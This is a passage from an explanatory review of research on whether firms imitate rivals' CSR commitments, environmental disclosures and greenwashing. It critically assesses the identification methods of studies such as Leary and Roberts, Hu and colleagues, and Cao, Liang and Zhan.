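The most common remedy is to compare a firm's claim this year with its peers' average last year. The lag rules out one direction of influence, since Alder's 2024 report cannot have caused Birch's 2023 report. It doesn't rule out shared causes, because many of them last for years or reach firms at different times. If a rule took effect for Alder and Birch in 2023 and for the other three firms in 2024, those three would appear to be copying the first two.

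Waiting a year also gives other things time to change. Leary and Roberts therefore used peers' debt in the same year, although they accept that this makes imitation harder to detect.

Fixed effects are separate constants for each firm, year or industry. A firm effect removes differences between firms that don't change over the period studied, such as a chairman's preference for long reports if he stays throughout. A year effect removes anything that moves all firms equally in a given year, such as a national law. Neither removes the effect of a rule that applies only to the cement industry in 2024. That requires an industry-by-year effect, which is a constant for each industry in each year. But if a firm's peers are all the other firms in its industry, adding this effect leaves only the mechanical slope of −(n − 1).

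Overlapping peer groups offer a way around this problem. When each firm has its own list of peers, two firms in the same industry and year can have different peer averages, so a researcher can remove the industry's shock and still compare them. *Peer Effects in Corporate Diversification* included industry-by-year effects as a check, and its result held. Cohen-Cole (2004) makes the related theoretical point that the reflection problem goes away in a model where people respond to more than one group.

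Partly overlapping peer groups also provide an instrument, which is something that affects the firm being studied only by changing its peers' behaviour. In the example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, Cedar is a peer of Birch but not of Alder, so a change at Cedar should affect Alder only through Birch. If Alder changes after Cedar does, Cedar probably influenced Birch, which then influenced Alder.

Alves applied this idea to directors' networks. If a cement maker shares a director with a bank, the instrument for the bank's CSR is the CSR of rival banks that have no social, industry or regional tie to the cement maker. The method fails if something affects both the rival banks and the cement maker, such as a national campaign by investors. Alves controlled for many such causes by including separate effects for each industry, headquarters region and state of incorporation in every year. Alves also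 found similar results by studying the deaths of directors, which break a link for reasons unrelated to CSR. However, the scores count only an agency's list of CSR strengths, and Alves found no peer effect in the agency's list of concerns, so the spread of good scores doesn't necessarily mean that good conduct spread.

### Leary and Roberts's instrument

Leary and Roberts asked whether companies copy each other's leverage, the share of their assets financed with debt. Finance chiefs cite their peers' choices in surveys, but firms in the same industry also have similar factories and prospects, so they would probably borrow similar amounts even without copying.

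Their instrument uses share prices, because companies whose shares have risen tend to have less debt and to issue more shares. For each company, they estimated how closely its monthly returns had followed the stock market and the rest of its industry, using up to five years of data (January 1985 to December 1989 for IBM in 1990). They then predicted the next year's returns and subtracted the predictions from the actual returns. The remainder should reflect news about that company alone. They averaged it over a firm's peers and lagged it by a year.

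The method removed most of what the firms' returns had in common, lowering the correlation between a firm's return and the average return of its industry peers from 0.37 to 0.02. In data from 1965 to 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in peers' leverage raised a firm's own leverage by about 10 percentage points, a larger effect than that of any other factor in the model. *When Do Peers Matter?*, by Francis, Hasan and Kostova, applied the method to 47 countries and found an effect of about 5 points.

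A company might still be responding to its rival's news, such as a successful product, rather than to its rival's debt. To separate the two, Leary and Roberts sorted their data into 25 groups by the size of peers' share-price news and the change in peers' leverage. At any given level of news, a firm's leverage rose or fell with its peers' leverage. When the change in peers' leverage was held fixed, the news made little difference. They concluded that firms mainly follow their peers' actions, but accepted that a peer's traits might matter when its debt also changes.

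The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that nobody knows the true process behind share prices, so the remainder may still contain something that the whole industry shares. To test this, they used news about companies in other industries that bought from a firm's peers but not from the firm itself. The effect on leverage was smaller but still there. They also replaced these customers 100 times with randomly chosen companies from the same industries. Most of these placebo estimates were insignificant, but more of those for leverage were significant than the 5% expected by chance.

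Smaller and less profitable firms responded to news about the leaders of their industry, but leaders did not respond to news about them. This one-way response is also hard to explain by a shock that affected every firm. It fits the learning motive, although Leary and Roberts do not rule out explanations based on competition.

Using the same instrument for environmental claims would be harder. A rise in a company's share price has a well-known connection to its debt but no obvious connection to its emissions report, and researchers can learn little about imitation from an instrument that barely changes the peers' claims. Leary and Roberts found that firms' research spending, investment and dividends didn't respond to peers' share-price news. This could mean that firms don't copy each other in these areas, or only that the instrument is too weak to detect copying.

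The other difficulty is that bad environmental news about one firm usually affects others too. Leary and Roberts mention the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which changed the outlook for regulation across the oil industry. If other oil companies rewrote their environmental reports afterwards, they were probably responding to the public and regulators at least as much as to anything BP published. Part of the effect of such an event could remain in BP's own share-price news even after the researchers subtracted the industry's average return.

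### Hu, Hao and Yu's test of Chinese polluters

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Intra-industry peer effect in corporate environmental information disclosure*, used the simpler remedies, a lag and company fixed effects. They studied 477 listed Chinese companies in heavily polluting industries from 2015 to 2019, and scored each company's reports on 13 items, such as spending on environmental investment, energy-saving measures and emissions compliance. A company got 1 point for describing an item in words and 2 for adding figures, except that a separate social responsibility or environmental report earned 2 points if published and none if not. Scores ranged from 0 to 24 out of a possible 26 and averaged 10.6.

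They then regressed each company's score on the average score of the other companies in its industry the year before. They controlled for the company's own previous score, its size, debt, profitability and growth, and a few other traits.

| Companies | Effect of peers' average last year | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.259 | 6.79 |
| State-controlled | 0.304 | 4.92 |
| Not state-controlled | 0.254 | 5.21 |

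A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as statistically significant. The coefficient of 0.259 means that a company scored about a quarter of a point higher for each extra point in its peers' average the year before. The peers' average has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so a typical difference between peer groups corresponds to a difference of about 0.7 points in a company's score on the 26-point scale. The coefficient on the company's own previous score was somewhat larger, at 0.337. The peer effect is therefore modest, but large enough to matter if it is real.

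The model's equation has no term for the year, and the tables list only company effects. Company effects remove each company's usual score, so the estimate depends on how scores change over time. Without year effects, a trend shared by all companies would count as imitation.

Suppose national pressure raised every company's score by one point a year, and no company ever looked at another's report. Regressing each company's score on its peers' average from the year before would still give a coefficient of 1. Controlling for the company's own previous score helps less than it seems to, because that score also reflects the company's own ups and downs, while averaging across peers smooths out such fluctuations and so follows the trend more closely. Controlling for company size may also absorb some of the trend, since companies tend to grow.

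Hu and colleagues argue that China's rules put pressure on listed companies to disclose, which makes such a trend quite likely. They don't report average scores for each year, so a reader cannot judge how strong it was. They could easily have included year effects, because peer averages differ between industries within each year. Year effects would not have accounted for rules aimed at one industry, such as a new standard for steel plants, but they would have removed the most obvious explanation other than imitation.

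The t-statistic of 6.79 also probably overstates the strength of the evidence. Companies in the same industry and year have almost the same peer average, so the 1,848 observations contain far fewer independent comparisons. Hu and colleagues report "robust" t-statistics but don't mention adjusting for this.

The paper's robustness test cannot help with any of these problems, because it only divides each score by a maximum score and runs the model again. Dividing the company's score and its peers' average by the same number does not change the coefficient or the t-statistic, so the table for this test has the same 0.259 and 6.79 as the original. The coefficients in the text, 0.264 for all companies and 0.293 for state-controlled ones, differ slightly from those in the table.

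The paper's evidence on motives has similar weaknesses. The peer coefficient was 0.511 for companies listed for less than five years and 0.259 for older ones. Hu and colleagues interpret this as learning by less experienced companies. That is plausible, but a newly listed company may also be catching up with rules that older companies met years ago, and its score would rise quickly even if it ignored its peers. The peer coefficient was also larger in provinces whose governments devoted more of their annual work reports to the environment, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that pressure leads companies to imitate. But such a government would presumably put pressure on all its companies, so direct pressure from officials explains the result at least as well.

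Splitting companies by profitability gives better evidence of imitation. The more and less profitable halves both responded to the average score of profitable peers (coefficients of 0.178 and 0.272, respectively), but neither responded to the average score of unprofitable ones. A national trend would not obviously produce this difference. The results by company size are less clear. Large companies followed other large companies (0.228), while small companies did not respond significantly to either group. Hu and colleagues conclude that imitation occurs mainly among large companies. However, the coefficient for small companies following other small ones was not much lower, at 0.186, and a smaller or noisier sample can make a real effect statistically insignificant.

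In the study, companies' scores rose and fell with their industry's scores from the year before, a pattern that either imitation or shared pressure would produce. Because the index counts only disclosure, Hu and colleagues leave to further research whether the peer effect leads to real environmental investment.

They nevertheless advise the government to publicise the best disclosers as benchmarks, so that others will follow. This should raise many companies' scores if companies copy each other, but their model leaves open whether they do. If scores rose together because of official pressure, publicity would change very little, and the government would do better to tighten the rules.

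## Do firms copy rivals' commitments and reports?

The best evidence that companies copy each other's commitments comes from close shareholder votes. A proposal that narrowly passes commits one company to something new for reasons that have little to do with its rivals or with industry-wide rules, so researchers can study how the rivals respond without running into the reflection problem. *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2019) found that when a CSR proposal narrowly passed at a US company, its rivals went on to adopt similar practices. The paper's 2016 draft has the fullest account of the method and figures.

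### Why a narrow vote works like a lottery

Shareholders of a US company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. On 19 May 2009, shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal producer, voted on whether to request a report on the company's response to pressure over its carbon dioxide emissions. The proposal failed with 45.6% of the votes. Two days later, shareholders of IDACORP, which owns an electric utility in Idaho, voted on whether the company should set numerical goals for cutting its greenhouse gases. That proposal passed with 51.2%.

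The general level of support for a shareholder proposal depends on the company's business, reputation and investors, but whether it ends with 50.1% or 49.9% may depend only on whether one fund manager remembered to vote. Passing is therefore nearly random among proposals that finish close to 50%, and the rivals of companies where a proposal just passed should be similar to the rivals of companies where one just failed. If the two groups of rivals differ a year later, the votes probably caused the difference. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

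The method needs many votes because only an average over many companies can cancel out differences that rivals had before the votes. In the year after the two meetings, IDACORP's 55 rivals had an average CSR score of −0.20 and Massey's 49 rivals had −0.62. Copying could explain that gap, but so could industry. Massey's rivals included Marathon Oil and IDACORP's included Northwest Natural Gas, and oil companies may well have scored worse than utilities before either vote.

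Very few votes end within a fraction of a point of 50%, so researchers use a wider window and correct for the differences that come with it:

rival's score = a + s × (vote share − 50) + jump × passed + chance

Here "passed" is 1 if the proposal passed and 0 if it failed. The slope s captures any gradual change in rivals' scores as the vote share rises, for example because companies with greener shareholders also have greener rivals. If a is −0.20, s is 0.01 and the jump is 0.16, the expected score for a company's rivals is −0.21 when the proposal got 49% of the vote and −0.03 when it got 51%. The slope accounts for 0.02 of this 0.18 difference and the jump for 0.16, and only the jump counts as an effect of the vote.

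For CSR scores, Cao and colleagues used a standard formula to set a window of 15.6 percentage points on either side of 50% support, which contained 135 votes. The window is wide enough to include proposals that clearly failed, such as one with 36% support, so the estimate relies partly on a straight line describing well how rivals' scores change with support.

Managers could also bias the comparison by lobbying against proposals that were about to pass. If they saw a proposal heading for 50.5% and persuaded a large investor to switch sides, the companies just below the line would be the ones with determined managers, and unusually many votes would end just under 50%. Cao and colleagues found no significant sign of such a pile-up (p = 0.16), although their test could easily miss some lobbying because so few proposals got more than half the votes. They also found that, in close votes, the two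 groups of rivals did not differ significantly beforehand in size, debt, profitability, market valuation or CSR score.

### Rivals and their scores

Cao and colleagues identified rivals using Hoberg and Phillips's product-based lists. They argue that industry codes would have worked less well because CSR is closely tied to products and often spans several industries. Companies had between 1 and 272 rivals, with an average of about 27. The data covered 3,452 rival companies and 1,407 votes from 1997 to 2011, including 431 votes on the environment. The same rival can appear after many votes, so there were 38,630 observations.

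Only 945 of those observations, or 2.4%, follow a proposal that passed. If the companies that passed them had the usual number of rivals, only about 34 proposals passed in the 15 years. The study therefore has many observations of rivals but fairly few events that they might have been copying.

The scores come from Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD), an agency whose analysts search public records, including those of strikes and violations of environmental law. KLD lists a company's good deeds as "strengths" and its harms as "concerns". Cao and colleagues divided the number of each by the maximum possible in its category, then subtracted concerns from strengths. If Alder, the invented cement maker, had two of five possible environmental strengths and one of four possible concerns, its environmental score would be 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The full score is the sum of four category scores: environment,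 employee relations, workforce diversity and community. It can range from −4 to 4, but the average was −0.13 and the standard deviation 0.42.

### How much the rivals changed

In the year after a vote, the rivals of companies where a proposal narrowly passed scored 0.16 higher than the rivals of companies where one narrowly failed. This is 38% of a standard deviation, which Cao and colleagues give as about 30%. On KLD's raw count of strengths minus concerns, the difference was 0.69, so it amounts to rather less than one extra good deed per rival. They repeated the estimate in many ways:

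| Version | Difference in rivals' scores | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.16 | 6.18 |
| Window half as wide | 0.10 | 2.28 |
| Window half as wide again | 0.12 | 4.26 |
| Change in score from the year before the vote | 0.10 | 3.69 |
| Rivals defined by industry code | 0.25 | 6.77 |
| One average score for each vote's rivals | 0.26 | 2.91 |
| Similar companies that are not rivals | −0.03 | −0.98 |

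The difference is positive in every version of the test that uses rivals, but it disappears for companies of similar size, debt and market valuation that sell different things. A market-wide trend would have affected those companies too. The effect is also absent when the researchers use a false passing mark of 45% or 55%, as expected if passing the vote is what matters.

The t-statistic of 6.18 overstates the evidence. The 5,507 observations come from 135 votes, and all the rivals of one company face the same vote, so the observations are not 5,507 separate tests. Cao and colleagues recognise this problem, and they address it most directly in the version that uses one average per vote. That version has a t-statistic of 2.91, which is still respectable and reflects the amount of evidence much better.

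The size of the effect is also hard to explain with the peer-average model. If each company has about 27 rivals, one company's score makes up 1/27 of its rivals' peer average. Suppose that a proposal passes, that the company's own score rises by 0.42 (one standard deviation), and that b is 0.5, so companies match half of any change in their peers' average. Each rival's score would then rise by only about 0.015, even after the rivals had copied one another's responses. The estimate of 0.16 is more than ten times as large.

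One explanation is that companies react much more strongly to a publicised vote at one rival than to ordinary changes in the average, which is plausible if the vote gets into the news. The other is that the estimate is too high, as estimates based on a few dozen events often are. Both may be true, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The results may not apply to ordinary companies. Most CSR proposals get little support, and companies with close votes tend to be large, with shareholders who already favour CSR. Cao and colleagues accept this limit but argue that it matters less for their study because competition over CSR should be strongest among these large companies.

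### Rivals added good deeds but did not clearly reduce harms

The score has two halves, strengths and concerns. The rivals' strengths rose by a statistically significant 0.07 relative to the other group (t = 2.16), while their concerns fell by 0.02, which was not significant (t = −0.79). Cao and colleagues interpret this as rivals launching new initiatives rather than reducing the harm they cause.

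Rivals may still have reduced harm. The margin of error around the second figure includes a fall of up to about 0.07, as large as the rise in strengths, so the two effects are not clearly different. Alves found the same split among companies linked through their directors, which makes the pattern more credible.

KLD's definitions also make good deeds easier to copy. A company can earn environmental strengths for pollution prevention, recycling and clean energy, and also for communication, such as signing a set of environmental principles or publishing a notably substantive environmental report. The concerns include hazardous waste, substantial emissions and large revenues from coal or oil. A company can sign a set of principles within weeks of a rival's vote, but a coal producer can't stop selling coal within the one year that Cao and colleagues allowed. The lack of a clear fall in concerns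 is therefore weak evidence about what the rivals would do over ten years.

The rivals also seemed to copy the subject of the proposal:

| Subject of the proposal | Rivals' environment score | Rivals' employee score | Rivals' diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Workforce diversity | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Employee relations | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

Rivals' environmental scores rose only after environmental proposals. General enthusiasm for CSR does not easily explain this, because it should have raised all three scores whatever the proposal's subject. But the estimated effects are too large to believe. The standard deviation of the environment score is 0.12, so a rise of 0.20 would mean that one vote at one rival moved a typical company past most of the others in the sample. The diversity and employee estimates are even larger, at more than two standard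 deviations. Most of them come from fewer than 150 observations, and a handful of votes probably produced them.

For studying greenwashing, the main limit of KLD scores is that they rate a company's practices, as far as an outside agency can see them, without comparing those practices with the company's claims. If Birch reacts to Alder's vote by publishing a good environmental report, its score can rise whether the report is candid or inflated, so the rise doesn't show whether Birch's claims became more or less accurate.

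### Copying a promise that nobody kept

Votes on these proposals are not binding, so a board can ignore a proposal that passed or carry out one that failed. Cao, Liang and Zhan therefore checked, in a later draft of *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, whether companies did what their shareholders asked. By one measure, passing a proposal made a company only about 10 percentage points more likely to carry it out.

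When a company carried out a proposal that had passed, its rivals' scores rose by 0.17. When it did not, the rise was 0.07 smaller, or about 0.10. Cao and colleagues conclude that the vote itself sends a strong signal, and that rivals respond more when action follows. If they are right, a commitment can spread even when the company that first made it doesn't keep it.

This result is important for the study of environmental claims, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the vote. Whether a proposal narrowly passes or fails is close to chance, but the board chooses whether to act on the vote. Boards may be more willing to act in industries where CSR is already growing, and rivals' scores would rise faster in those industries anyway. The difference of 0.07 is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

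It is also hard to tell whether a company has carried out a proposal. Two of the three measures count any rise in the company's score after the vote, whatever the cause, one using KLD's scores and the other a different agency's. For the third, the researchers searched company websites, filings and news stories. They counted a proposal as carried out if the company changed its behaviour, for example by publishing a new report in response, or if the board had recommended a vote in favour beforehand. But a board can recommend a proposal, and a company can publish a report, without changing anything in its factories. Some of the companies counted as having carried out their proposals may therefore have been decoupling.

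### Why did the rivals' share prices fall?

Cao and colleagues also measured abnormal returns, the part of a share price change that the movement of the whole market doesn't predict, from the day before the vote to the day after. Rivals of companies where a proposal passed had abnormal returns 0.6% to 1% lower than rivals of companies where one failed. In an earlier study of the same kind of vote, Flammer found that passing a proposal raised the voting company's own share price by about 1% on the day.

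The 2016 draft interprets the fall as a sign of competitive threat. On this reading, investors expect the newly responsible company to take customers from its rivals, and the rivals respond by improving their own CSR. The copying was clearest where the voting company's products faced more competitive pressure than usual. Rivals' scores rose by 0.17 in those cases, against a statistically insignificant 0.05 elsewhere. Rivals with little money to spare lost more on the stock market and improved their scores less (by 0.08, against 0.21 for those with more). This makes sense if investors can tell which companies won't be able to catch up.

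To rule out other motives, Cao and colleagues turned to companies in strategic alliances with the voting company, such as joint ventures. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of share prices:

| Explanation | Rivals' share prices | Partners' share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Companies learn that CSR pays | Rise | Rise |
| Companies follow the herd at a cost | Fall | Fall |
| CSR helps a company against its competitors | Fall | Rise |

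The 2016 draft adopts the competitive explanation because partners' returns were 1.17% higher when a proposal passed, while rivals' were 0.58% lower. The figure for partners is only weakly significant and is based on 242 observations.

In the later draft, Cao and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same two figures. They argue that partners share information and so make well-judged decisions, while competitors know less and try to "keep up with the Joneses". On this reading, rivals' share prices fall because investors expect their companies to waste money on copying. As evidence, they report that the rivals lost market share between the first and second years after the vote. In the 2019 article, they returned to the competitive threat as the explanation. According to its summary, the lower returns occurred among the rivals that had more difficulty catching up, which agrees with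 the 2016 result for companies short of money.

The 2016 draft also reports that, two years after the vote, rivals of companies where a proposal passed were more profitable than rivals of companies where one failed, and their sales were growing about 3 percentage points faster. The improvement came entirely from rivals that were not short of money. These results do not fit well with the later draft, which reports a loss of market share. Companies that grow faster than similar companies would probably lose market share relative to them only if their own markets were expanding faster. A vote at another company is unlikely to have expanded the market, so faster market growth would mean that the two groups of rivals were less alike than the design assumes.

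The share-price test also rules out learning less firmly than the table suggests. Suppose Alder passes a CSR proposal and its shares rise, while Birch's shares fall because investors expect Birch to lose customers to Alder. Birch's managers could still conclude from Alder's share price that CSR is profitable and adopt the same policy. Birch would then be both learning and competing, and the share prices would match what Cao and colleagues found.

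Financial analysts would be a simpler explanation for the copying, because one analyst often follows several competitors and comments on their CSR, but they probably don't carry practices from one company to the next. The copying effect mostly disappeared when the later draft defined peers as companies with the same analysts instead of similar products. Copying was stronger among rivals with many analysts (0.20) than among those with few (0.09), perhaps because analysts make a company more anxious about lagging behind.

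Liang described the result as a "multiplier" effect in *Corporate social responsibility programmes have ripple effects* (Sim, 2018), an article from Singapore Management University. According to the 2016 draft, governments could promote CSR in a few companies and let competition spread it to the rest. Hu and colleagues gave China's government similar advice. There is evidence that rivals would follow, but if they mainly do so with new initiatives and reports, the policy might do little to reduce emissions.

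### Do companies copy what rivals write?

*Institutional pressures and ESG disclosure similarity* (2026) tests whether companies start to write alike, which a score of how much they do can't show. It uses shareholder letters, the personal messages from chief executives or chairs that open many annual reports. No rule prescribes a format for these letters, and their writers choose the topics. If companies imitate their competitors' claims, one might expect competitors' letters to raise the same issues.

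The researchers started with the 600 companies in a European share index, excluded banks and other financial firms, and found usable letters from 156 companies for the 2022 financial year. They marked every specific statement in the letters on 18 topics, such as renewable energy, waste and employee training. The more the topics in two companies' letters overlapped, the more similar the researchers considered the companies.

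The study then examines what similar companies have in common, using the three pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described. EU membership stands for coercive pressure, because EU companies face the same directives. A shared culture, such as Nordic or Germanic Europe, stands for normative pressure, and a shared industrial sector stands for mimetic pressure, or imitation.

The 136 companies with complete data form 9,180 possible pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each company appears in 135 of them, so one unusual letter affects all 135. To account for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the companies' characteristics at random and checked how often the shuffled data produced as strong a link as the real data.

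| What two companies share | Link with similar topics | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | 0.002 | 0.336 |
| Culture | 0.016 | 0.0045 |
| EU membership status | −0.003 | 0.277 |

Companies in the same sector were no more alike than chance would predict. Only shared culture was significantly linked to similarity, and the link was small. The researchers acknowledge that it may reflect shared languages and writing habits rather than shared values.

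This result is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, mainly because sector is a poor proxy for imitation. The classification divides the whole economy into only 11 sectors, so an airline and a lift maker can both count as industrial companies without sharing any customers. Cao and colleagues matched companies by product and found an effect that disappeared among companies that were not rivals. A study that treats broad sectors as peer groups would probably miss much of the copying between close competitors.

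The letters also come from a single year, so even if two companies in one sector wrote about the same topics, nobody could tell whether either had read the other's letter first. A study of copying would have to show one company taking up a topic after a rival did.

Companies could also be copying each other across sectors. Solutions for climate change appeared in 63% of the letters, far more than any other topic. If companies in every sector took up the topic because everyone else was writing about it, companies in the same sector would be no more alike than companies in different ones. A comparison by sector would then not reveal the copying, just as a standardised gap does not reveal exaggeration by a whole industry. The researchers looked for both agreement and disagreement on every topic, and found no disagreement in any letter.

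### Why free text shows less copying than scored reports

Hu and colleagues found that Chinese polluters' disclosure scores followed their industry's average, but the study of European letters found no such pattern. The results differ partly because a disclosure score measures how much a company publishes, while the study of letters measures which topics it chooses. If one company publishes a long report on water, a rival might publish an equally long one on recycling. Their scores would rise together, but their topics would not match. A company under pressure to keep up may care more about publishing at least as much as its rivals than about covering the same topics.

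Scored reports are also easier to copy. A company can see that a rival reports its energy use and emissions, and add figures for the same items to its own report. Reporting standards make this simpler by listing the items in a fixed order. The letter has no such checklist, and a chief executive who repeated a competitor's message might look foolish to shareholders who own both companies. The study of letters also suggests that imitation is weaker where companies can't easily compare themselves item by item. It cites Huang and co-authors (2024), who found that companies tend to follow their industry's average level of ESG disclosure rather than the best companies' practice. Companies can easily find an industry average for scores, but an average would mean almost nothing for letters.

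When coding the letters, the researchers also left out general statements about "sustainability" that had no clear strategy behind them, because such statements are too vague to compare. That is reasonable for a study of topics, but a company that wants to look green at no cost is likely to borrow just this kind of language. If two letters both promised "a more sustainable future for all", the study would not count that as a similarity.

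The letters could also be a better guide than the scores to how much companies imitate each other when nobody requires them to. Companies in one industry face many of the same rules, standards and questions from investors, and these affect scored reports more than letters. Zampone and co-authors (2023) attribute similar sustainability reporting within a sector partly to the similar expectations that companies face. If they are right, some of what looks like copying in scored reports is companies responding to the same requirements.

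To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same companies' letters and scored reports over several years, with rivals defined by product. If companies were copying, a new topic or phrase in one company's letter would appear in its closest competitors' letters a year later. If only the scored reports changed together, shared rules and standards would be the more likely cause.

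## Does greenwashing itself spread between firms?

Some studies of the gap between firms' claims and conduct have found that a firm exaggerates more when its peers do. Others have found that a firm exaggerates less once some of its neighbours or competitors become cleaner or easier to check. Most of this work is recent and Chinese, and it rarely separates imitation from shared causes as well as the studies of close shareholder votes did for commitments.

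### Firms that share directors

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Peer effects of ESG greenwashing within board networks*, found that greenwashing spreads between companies that share directors. They attribute this to information that directors carry between boards, to social pressure and to competition. They also tested whether linked companies only copy the surface of each other's ESG reports, and concluded that the companies use more sophisticated strategies. That fits the idea that directors pass on knowledge outsiders can't get from reading the reports, such as how a company inflated its claims and whether anyone noticed.

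Greenwashing companies at first had abnormally high share returns and cheaper debt, but investors later turned against them. Directors involved in the spread tended to have higher pay and longer tenure, and their companies received more environmental subsidies. A board that looked at a linked company during the early period would see greenwashing working and could copy it before the losses appeared.

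But boards don't choose directors at random. The chairman of Birch, the invented cement maker, might like bold claims and recruit a director from Alder because Alder makes them too. The two companies' gaps would then be similar even if the director never mentioned ESG reports. Alves dealt with this problem by studying links that broke because a director died. Chen and colleagues report that their result survives "robust identification strategies", but their abstract doesn't name these strategies or give a sample size or coefficient. The abstract is evidence for the direction of the effect, but it gives little information about its size.

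*Peer Effects on Corporate Social Responsibility Engagement of Chinese Construction Firms* (2024) found that CSR engagement also spreads through shared directors, and more strongly where boards are more independent. Chen and colleagues found that greenwashing spread more where corporate governance was weak. The comparison is loose, because the first study covers only construction firms and the two measure different things. Still, a well-governed board may be more selective about which of its directors' ideas it adopts.

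### Followers and leaders in an industry

Zhang, Zhang and Yang's May 2026 preprint, *A Study on the Industry Peer Effect of Corporate ESG Greenwashing Behavior*, defines peers in the more usual way, as companies in the same industry. It covers industrial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2012 to 2022 and reports a significant peer effect. Companies that trail their industry's leaders imitate the leaders' greenwashing, which makes the decision less risky and reduces the moral pressure they feel. In highly competitive industries, companies greenwash to hold their market position. The abstract includes no coefficient and no method for separating imitation from causes that companies in an industry share.

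If companies imitate each other to learn, followers should copy leaders. Leary and Roberts found a similar one-way response in corporate debt, which a shock to the whole industry could not easily explain. The same argument is weaker for disclosure, because new rules and investors' questions often reach the largest companies first. If a stock exchange asks its biggest members for ESG reports one year and the rest three years later, the leaders' disclosure scores rise first and the followers' later. Unless the companies' conduct also improves, the gap between disclosure and conduct widens in the same order, even without imitation.

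*Digital Ripples in Industries* (2025) reports a similar test of 1,403 Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2022. The researchers compared each company's standardised gap between environmental disclosure and performance with the average gap among other companies in its industry. Companies whose peers had larger gaps had larger gaps themselves, a result significant at the 1% level. Companies with more institutional investors, such as pension funds, were more likely to follow their peers. The researchers' explanation is that such investors care mainly about profit.

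Angrist warned about this kind of regression, and the study's basic model doesn't account for new rules that affect a single industry. The researchers took several precautions against shared causes, but they applied them to their main question, which is about digital technology.

The studies also disagree about which companies copy. Zhang, Zhang and Yang found copying among companies behind the leaders, whereas Chen and colleagues found a stronger effect in larger companies with higher market positions. Both could be right if followers watch the leaders of their own industry, while leaders, who have nobody ahead of them, learn from other industries through their directors. Testing this would require one model that includes both industry peers and companies linked through directors.

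*Contagious greenwashing investment* (2024) also looks for contagion, among ESG mutual funds in the same fund family. These funds may make similar claims for shared reasons, such as having one marketing department write for all of them. To separate a fund's reaction to its sister funds from the family's influence on every fund, the paper uses the spread of returns across funds as an instrument. This works only if the spread affects a fund's green claims solely through the other funds' claims. That is a demanding assumption, because a fund with poor returns may exaggerate its greenness to keep its investors.

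### When a neighbour becomes a certified green factory

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology certifies "green factories" through a demonstration project. *绿色标杆如何“以点带面”抑制企业“漂绿”行为* (2026), a study of mainland-listed companies from 2013 to 2023, found that certification reduced greenwashing among uncertified companies in the same place and industry. The researchers attribute this to learning, competition and spillovers through networks. They also found less greenwashing among the certified companies' suppliers and customers.

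The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose the average gap among uncertified cement makers in cities with a newly certified plant falls from 0.5 before the certification to 0.3 afterwards, a fall of 0.2. Over the same years, the average gap among uncertified cement makers in cities without such a plant falls from 0.4 to 0.35, a fall of 0.05. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, 0.15. A national trend that lowered both groups' gaps by the same amount would cancel out.

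The estimate would still include the effects of anything else that happens only in cities with certified plants. For example, a local government that wants its factories certified may also send more inspectors to uncertified ones. The effect was stronger where environmental regulation was weaker, which makes inspectors less likely to be the whole explanation. But it was also stronger among state-owned companies, which officials can most easily instruct. The study's abstract gives no coefficient, so it is unclear whether the effect is large enough to matter.

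Customers can also push their suppliers toward greenwashing. Wang, Zhou and He (2026), in *绿色金融政策对企业“漂绿”的供应链溢出效应*, studied China's pilot zones for green finance, where the government tests ways of using credit and investment to encourage cleaner business. They found that having customers inside the zones led suppliers outside them to greenwash. These customers increased both the suppliers' need to meet green standards and the cost of meeting them, which strained the suppliers' finances. The effect was stronger among suppliers with less stable customers, less media attention and executives who knew less about environmental matters.

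Both studies cover supply chains in mainland China over almost the same years, but their findings point in opposite directions. One possible reason is that a certified plant shows its partners how to become cleaner, while a customer with a green-finance target mostly wants its suppliers to look clean. A supplier that can't afford a new furnace could satisfy such a customer by improving its report.

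### When competitors adopt digital technology

*Digital Ripples in Industries* finds that companies greenwash less when others in their industry adopt more digital technology. The paper suggests that companies copy their peers' technology, which makes their own environmental data easier to trace, and that they face less pressure to exaggerate once their peers exaggerate less. It also suggests that the quality of disclosure becomes more alike across the industry.

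They measured digital adoption by counting more than 100 keywords, including terms for artificial intelligence and blockchain, in annual reports. This is an awkward measure for a study of exaggeration, because a company can mention blockchain without using it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the book value of companies' digital equipment and other digital assets, and again found less greenwashing, which answers much of the objection.

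A similar objection remains to their finding that greenwashing starts to fall once more than half the companies in an industry are digital. They counted a company as digital if its annual report contained even one keyword, so the 50% threshold may reflect the words companies use more than their technology.

To deal with shared causes, they used a government pilot programme for supply-chain technology that began in 2018 and covered 55 cities and 266 companies. Greenwashing fell in industries with many pilot companies relative to those with few, and the two groups had followed similar paths before 2018. The researchers argue that the choice of pilots had little to do with green claims, because experts judged applicants on their supply chains and digital technology. But the researchers also report that the experts considered "green development potential", so industries with many pilot companies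 may have been about to improve anyway.

The researchers also used three instruments, including the one that Leary and Roberts built from peers' share-price news. This instrument works only if the news affects a company's greenwashing solely through its peers' digital technology. But good news about a rival could tempt a company to copy many things about it, including its green claims.

The gap narrowed for two reasons. Companies with more digital peers had better performance scores than others with the same disclosure score, and lower disclosure scores than others with the same performance score. Part of the decline in greenwashing may come from companies saying less. If so, some of them have only moved from greenwashing to what Delmas and Burbano call "silent brown", which is more honest but doesn't improve their environmental performance.

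### Do late joiners only sign?

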